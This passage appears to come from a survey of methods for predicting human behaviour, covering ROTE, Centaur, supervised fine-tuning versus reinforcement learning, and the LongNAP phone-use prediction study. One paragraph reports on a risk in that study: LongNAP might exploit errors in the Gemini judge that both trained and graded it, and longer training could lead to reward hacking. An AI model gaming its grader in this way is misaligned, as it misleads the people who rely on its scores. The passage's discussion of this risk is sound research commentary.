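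Like a reward function, a program can also work in a new environment. Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, then moved the agent to a different grid. ROTE predicted the agent's behaviour there better than the other methods did, without revising its programs.

These tests favour programs, though. Rules for patrolling an area are common in video game code, which language models have probably seen, and the people in the study were told to follow such rules. Overall, ROTE predicted these people about as well as other people could. It did better than human observers on some repetitive routines, such as walking in an L shape, but worse when someone pursued a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Routines may be easier to describe as programs than the pursuit of a goal, which may still require some form of planning.

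### Training a language model on what people did

Training on human behaviour can add to the general knowledge a language model gets from text. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) presents Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. The paper argues for a single model that covers many kinds of behaviour, whereas prospect theory, for instance, describes how people make choices but not how they learn, plan or explore. A model may be able to predict new participants in a familiar experiment just by knowing how people usually respond, so experiments unlike those in the training data better test whether it has learned something general.

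There are two main ways to train a language model to predict actions. Let $x_i$ be a situation, $y_i$ what the person did next, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to the prediction $y$. *Select and Improve* (2026) writes the two objectives, for language models in general, as

$$\text{Supervised fine-tuning:}\quad \max_\pi \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$
$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad \max_\pi \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[R(x_i, y)\big].$$

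Supervised fine-tuning makes the recorded actions more probable, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as closely related to behavioural cloning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own predictions and learns from their scores. The reward $R$ measures how accurate a prediction is, not what the person values, so it is not a reward model of the kind that IRL learns.

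Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can lead to different predictions even with unlimited data. Suppose that after waking up, someone opens her messages on 50% of mornings, her email on 30% and a map on 20%. Supervised fine-tuning learns these probabilities, so a prediction drawn from the model is right 38% of the time. If a correct prediction earns 1 and a wrong one 0, reinforcement learning favours always predicting messages, which is right 50% of the time. But the model then gives the other actions no probability, so it would be a poor source of probabilities for Bayes' rule. An observer who only wants a single guess could also take the most probable answer from the supervised model.

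*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on a month of phone use by 20 people. Gemini turned 1.9 million screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. A model had to predict the next eight descriptions from the 16 before them. The researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth week.

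Their system, LongNAP, uses Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. It reasons about what the person is doing, searches its notes on the person's past behaviour, and then makes a prediction. During training it produces four predictions at a time. Gemini 3.0 Flash scores each from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. These are the average scores:

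| Model | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | No training or examples | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | Examples from the person's past | 0.20 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Examples from the person's past | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | LongNAP, with reinforcement learning | 0.38 |

The supervised model also lacked LongNAP's reasoning and notes, so the training objective alone may not explain the gap between 0.21 and 0.38. Shaikh and colleagues removed these features one at a time for five of the users. LongNAP scored 0.30 without reasoning and 0.32 without the search through its notes, while supervised fine-tuning averaged about 0.20 for the same users. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help, but no test removed both features at once, so its separate contribution is unclear.

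LongNAP also trained on scores from the same Gemini judge that graded it in the test, so it could have learned to exploit the judge's errors. Two of the researchers checked pairs of predictions against what the person had done, and LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons, while the supervised model won 29.5%. This makes exploiting the judge less likely to be the main explanation for LongNAP's scores, but the researchers still warn that longer training could lead to reward hacking.

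Much of LongNAP's accuracy came from training on the person whose actions it predicted. A model trained on ten people and tested on five others scored about 0.26, compared with 0.38 for models trained on those five people. The model trained on other people still did better than Gemini with examples from the person's past, which scored about 0.23. Even the personal models were unreliable, with only 17% of their predictions scoring 0.5 or more. A prediction that scores 0.5 gets the main actions right but may miss details or get the order wrong.

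Shaikh and colleagues also built a simple assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. This could be useful for routine tasks, but they point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps her procrastinate. A good assistant would need to infer the action she intends to take, which can differ from the next action LongNAP learns to predict.
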